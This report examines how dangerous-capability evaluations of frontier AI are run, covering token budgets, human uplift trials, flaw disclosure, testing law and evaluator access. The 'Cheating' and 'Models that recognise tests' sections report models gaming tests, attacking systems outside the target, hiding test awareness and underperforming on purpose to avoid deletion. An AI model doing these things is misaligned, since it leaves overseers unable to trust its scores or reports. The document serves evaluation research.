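When evaluators test a model alone, its score depends on how much computing they allow, which they usually cap with a token limit. In tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave agents much higher limits than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

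Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain cost twice as much as the one before. But a run with a 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The token budget also affects estimates of progress. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that trend steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

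Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

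More computing doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores rose when they went beyond the budgets that published evaluations typically use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
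| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is more informative, because a more than 600-fold increase in its budget had almost no effect on scores. But on AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

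AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit and learn within seconds whether it works, while a novice growing cells may wait days to discover that a piece of advice was wrong. The experiment by McFadyen and colleagues gives this some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer added 25.2 points when they received feedback on whether each was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't.

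That experiment gave a model full credit if any of its answers was right. Someone without an answer key would have to choose among the answers, so such scores overstate the help a person would get on a problem that is hard to check.

Results also depend on evaluators' skill. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. In its checklist, AISI tells its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot, guard against leaked test data and fix serious failures in the set-up. They should also report attempts that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

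The protocol also distinguishes attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A state's hackers might match or exceed AISI's best result. A low-budget test may be a better guide to what a beginner could do, so a report that gives scores at several budgets is more useful than one that gives only the highest.

### What people get out of a model

People in trials used far fewer tokens than agents do. The heaviest user in the Active Site trial consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allows for one attempt at a hacking task. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because an agent's total includes text that it rereads at every step. Even so, the participants did most of the work themselves.

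The novices also had to think of their own questions, while benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test use questions that experts wrote in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. This may help explain why models in Zhang's study often scored higher alone than novices did when using them.

Poor prompts also held novices back at the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied. But some people who knew little about such contests used the AI to learn concepts they lacked, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. A criminal with months to spare could do the same, so a short trial may understate what a persistent beginner would achieve.

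The Active Site researchers suspect that their participants' four hours of training in using language models were not enough. They could test this by randomly assigning some participants to much longer training.

In hacking, agents largely remove the need for a person to describe what happened and carry out the next step, but in a laboratory the model still needs someone to do both.

### Models that are already out of date

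A trial's results apply to the models that were available when it began. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it nearly quadruples over the nine months of RAND's hacking trial. Newer models are probably part of why Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve all of the RAND trial's challenges.

Benchmark results go out of date just as quickly, but evaluators can rerun a benchmark within days. The latest benchmark score therefore usually describes a newer model than the latest trial does, which makes the two kinds of evidence seem to disagree more than they do.

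For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration of model, task and users. This applies to both large and small effects. An old trial doesn't always understate what an ordinary user could get from a new model, because developers may have strengthened their safeguards since. Defenders may also have better models, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone don't account for this.

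### Cheating

An agent can also score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts any action that breaks the rules or falls outside the scope of the task as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for the solution and attacking systems that were not the target.

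None of the prompts told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models tried to cheat at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

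An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, they contain no successful cheating. It can't depend on the models to report cheating, because when it asked them, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In 87% of its cheating cases, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for reviewers to check.

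How much cheating distorts a measure of danger depends on how the agent cheats. Finding the answer online doesn't demonstrate any hacking ability, but breaking into the computer running the test does, even though that computer wasn't the intended target.

METR (2026) encountered the problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time, and the answer depended mainly on how it counted the cheating:

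| Cheating runs counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model tested with the same agent software.

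Human trials have a milder version of this problem. Some of Zhang's participants found test questions posted online, and four people in the Active Site control group said they had occasionally used AI. AI use in a control group makes the measured uplift too small, but excluding those four people didn't change the study's conclusions.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike cheating, deliberate underperformance makes a model's score understate its ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which worked out the right answers to a chemistry test but submitted a failing set after reading a note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

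A model can do this only if it suspects it is being tested, and models increasingly do. O'Brien reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified UK AISI's tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous model. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators can't assume that a model will mention its suspicions.

A test can still be useful when the model recognises it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the tasks in a test match those in ordinary use, whatever makes a model suspicious in the test will probably make it suspicious in ordinary use too, so the test is still representative. By this reasoning, recognition is less of a problem for trials with people than for exams about weapons, because a participant asking how to keep cells alive looks much like any other student.

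A model's recognition that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of how it tends to behave. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when they reasoned less about being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that, without countermeasures, this recognition compromises evaluations' conclusions.

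A high score on a capability test is strong evidence of the ability once evaluators have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. A low score shows only that the model didn't demonstrate the ability under the test conditions. OpenAI has acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably detect GPT-6 Astra holding back. However, the experiments gave models a reason to do badly, and they don't show that any model in the table held back.

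### Patterns in the biological trials

A literature search in mid-2026 found eleven trials that compared people doing biological work with and without AI. These came from nine studies, two of which were counted twice because they tested people at different skill levels. The search was not systematic and did not include Amazon's study of weapon plans.

Most of the studies found a benefit from AI, but few could rule out chance. Two of the clearest results came from Zhang's study and Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's trial, plans by biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. Both studies measured written work. The two laboratory studies, at Active Site and Los Alamos, found no significant effect on whether people completed the procedure.

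The studies' results differ on who benefits most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 people with doctorates gained an average of 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale, while 50 students gained 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's hacking trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, although that difference was uncertain too.

Refusals don't fully explain the small effects in the early trials. RAND's planning exercise used models that refused many questions and OpenAI's trial used a research version with fewer safeguards, but neither showed a significant benefit.

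Trials with newer models have tended to find larger effects. For example, in a 2025 trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. But the tasks and participants changed along with the models, so the trend can't be attributed to better models alone.

The search found no laboratory trial with experienced biologists, so nobody can yet say whether the gap between written and practical work is as wide for them as for novices.

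### Do benchmarks overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

Hong and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained novices, and the trial may understate what more proficient novices could do.

The evidence against relying on the benchmarks is strongest in laboratory biology. Before the Active Site trial began, a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet in the trial, novices with access to models of that generation completed the tasks no more often than people with only the internet. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process, as they would in a real attempt.

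However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models also gave bad advice that newer ones often avoid. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because they didn't test AI models built for biology or tools that automate laboratory work.

For hacking, the evidence suggests that trials understate the danger. Participants in RAND's trial almost never finished the harder chains, but within months an agent could finish them with simple prompts. A company's real network may have defences that the challenges lacked, but this limitation affects the trial and the automated test equally.

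Models can do more of the work in cyberattacks than in weapon design. A model can write a complete phishing email, and an agent can run its own exploits, so automated scores in these areas are a fairly direct guide to what an attacker could obtain. In a laboratory, the model supplies only advice. A benchmark measures how good that advice could be if someone asked the right questions, while a trial measures how much of it a particular group of people managed to use.

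Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same participants a written test and the matching laboratory task, with the same models available for both. If people wrote down the correct method but then failed to carry it out in the laboratory, the written test would be overstating the danger. If participants randomly assigned extra training in using the models succeeded much more often than the rest, trials without that training would be understating it.

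## Legal, ethical and practical limits on this research

A trial that gave the same people a written test and the matching laboratory task might cost as much as Active Site's $1.9 million study. Phishing researchers need consent from people they intend to deceive, and testers of hacking agents have to keep the agents from reaching anyone outside the test. Even with these precautions, a study may be illegal to run or too hazardous to publish in full, and researchers outside the large developers may not get the access they need.

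### What researchers leave out

Most of the teams withheld some material. Heiding and colleagues withheld their main phishing prompt, the New York University team withheld scripts from its ransomware prototype, and OpenAI withheld the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into. These omissions make misuse harder, but they also stop other researchers from repeating the work. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific kept their laboratory test secret for a different reason, which was to keep it out of training data.

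How much a reader loses depends on what a paper leaves out. Someone who wants to know how often an agent succeeds needs the number of attempts, but not the exploit itself. One success in a single attempt and one in 200 both show that the agent can do the task, but suggest very different risks.

Developers' reports also often omit basic facts about method that would be harmless to publish (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Some use an altered version of a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes, and others give scores only for models with safeguards on.

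STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The threat model, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, who or what graded them, and how well human graders agreed |
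| Elicitation | The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | The uncertainty in the scores and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | What would disprove the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

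Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so no single test has to meet all 28. A test with expert graders and a human baseline would have to meet 23.

Anthropic didn't say what the ± figures meant in its trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out uplift above the level the company considered acceptable for Sonnet 4. A label of a few words would have settled this without helping anyone build a weapon.

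STREAM includes preliminary guidance on trials like that one, but its main criteria don't cover them. It also assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard.

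McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing genuinely hazardous details with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the public report. This lets someone outside the company check the evidence, but readers have to trust that the checker is competent and independent.

### Reporting flaws before publishing them

When an agent finds a real software flaw during a test, publishing the details immediately could help attackers before anyone has fixed it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and write a fix. The finder publishes the details after users have had time to install the fix. Finders usually set a deadline so that maintainers can't ignore them. Google's Project Zero team gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they meet that deadline, waits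 another 30 days before publishing the details.

Irregular and OpenAI both reported the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, but withheld the details. Until the details are public, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws were or how well protected the targets were. This matters because Astra's Critical rating depends on what counts as a hardened target.

Anthropic had the same problem on a larger scale when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it could describe very few of them. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes of documents describing them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's text, and it changes if the text does. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, the hash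 doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

Maintainers may not be able to fix flaws as fast as agents report them. If a project can fix 20 flaws a month and starts receiving 60 genuine reports a month, its backlog grows by 40 a month. After six weeks, a newly reported flaw would wait three months for a fix, and every later report would miss a 90-day disclosure deadline.

False reports add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source data transfer tool curl, ended its payments for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Evaluators can help by confirming each flaw and proposing a fix before they report it, though this makes testing slower and more expensive. Longer deadlines would also help maintainers, but they would give a criminal's agent more time to find the same flaw.

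### Laws that restrict testing

Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even if the motive is research. Evaluators therefore attack networks they built themselves or get the owner's permission. A company can't give permission for its suppliers' systems, so an authorised test may have to leave out systems that a criminal would attack.

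Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, so it is unclear who, if anyone, commits an offence when an agent picks an outside target by itself. After the incidents of July 2026, though, evaluators would find it harder to argue that they could not have expected an agent to do this.

Developers also restrict this research through their terms of use. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids people from bypassing safeguards to get harmful output unless the company has authorised it. A researcher who does this without authorisation may lose their account and be unable to finish the study.

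US law requires laboratories to register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and makes it a crime to develop biological agents as weapons. Laboratory trials therefore have to use harmless substitutes, which evaluators must carefully validate with experts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

US export controls can apply even if nothing leaves the country, because they treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export. An international team might need a licence before sharing a result with all its members. The rules generally exempt published information, but this is little help to researchers who keep details private for safety.

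### Nuclear testing with the US government

Secrecy law restricts nuclear research most. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never had access to government files. An outside evaluator who wrote an accurate answer key for a test of weapon design could create secret information. Without access to government secrets, the evaluator also might not know whether the key was right.

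Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA tested a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where its specialists could ask questions that Anthropic's staff weren't allowed to see. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share outside that environment. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

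In 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful prompts in a set of artificial test conversations and had raised no false alarms. But if the set included 150 harmless prompts, for example, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. If one real conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms for each dangerous one.

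Anthropic published these figures for the classifier but doesn't publish the NNSA's results on what Claude itself can do, so the public doesn't know how much uplift the government found. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Wired that a reassuring result might mean only that the model had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data. That would still be good news about the model tested, but it would be little evidence about a later model trained on different data.

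Private researchers can study parts of the problem that don't involve weapon design, as Amazon did with its scenario about stealing and smuggling nuclear material. The design questions have to stay with governments. State evaluators can also draw on secret information about threats when deciding what to test, as the AI Security Institute points out.

### Protecting good-faith testers

In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer outside researchers a "safe harbor". Its legal part would be a promise not to sue people who test the developers' models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Its technical part would be a promise not to suspend those people's accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

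Governments have adopted only limited legal protections for this research. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover testing whether a chatbot will give advice about weapons. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as developers' control of their own platforms. In December 2025, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

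Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a similar voluntary commitment for AI testing in January 2026.

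The main objection is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. A developer that sees someone asking for help with a pathogen can't tell whether that person is a researcher or a criminal, and waiting to find out could be dangerous. Requiring researchers to register beforehand would mostly solve this, but it lets the developer or whoever else keeps the register turn away critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants instead.

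A company can waive only its own legal claims, so a promise from OpenAI not to sue would not protect a researcher whose agent broke into another company's systems. Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still get the same refusals from models as other users.

### Who gets access

Researchers with ordinary accounts can test a model only with its safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rarely built a working exploit for ordinary accounts but usually did so for vetted ones. Researchers without vetted access could easily mistake the effect of the safeguards for a limit on the model's ability.

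Trusted partners such as UK AISI can test models with safeguards off, but only if the developer cooperates. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

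Developers have begun to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has given a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

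This gives METR more freedom than it had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of the arrangements differ considerably:

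| Arrangement | Access | Redactions | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require them within agreed categories, and decides what falls in each | Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
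| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the agreement provides. But Transluce accepts no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

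The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. A model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

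Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise but credits it with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. He is less sure about Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, because it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and that looks to him much like contract work.

The OpenAI agreements concern whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how much a released model helps a criminal. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which specialises in biological misuse, but these evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

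A good test also requires more than access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, says that evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Few developers of closed models would share their weights, so outsiders will rarely be able to repeat the most important tests exactly.

### Secret evidence and release decisions

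METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, redactions had removed little that was important to the conclusions.

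METR's access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data was still valuable. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without an outside evaluator, the public might never have known that this was open to dispute.

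Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions and tell good evaluators from weak or overly friendly ones. Developers would benefit too, because they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy those methods.

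Cotra's argument is about the risk of losing control of AI, and it is harder to apply to weapons. A transcript of a model giving correct advice about a pathogen may be the best evidence of danger, but it is also what an attacker would want. There is a good case for keeping such material secret permanently. A developer that had to publish every result might also run fewer tests.

Commercial secrecy is harder to justify, because the company being judged decides what to withhold and benefits from withholding it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, since helping rivals move faster could make AI development more dangerous. But outsiders can't judge how much weight that reason deserves without seeing the redacted evidence.

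An obvious compromise is for the company to share unredacted material in confidence with an outside reader, and a British parliamentary committee has asked to be that reader. In late November, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on AI research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that protecting commercial information from publication doesn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

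Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and members of parliament may lack the expertise to assess the evidence. A technical regulator with a duty of confidentiality would be better suited to assess it. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' risk reports on new models, but in Britain and the United States developers can still largely choose who sees theirs.
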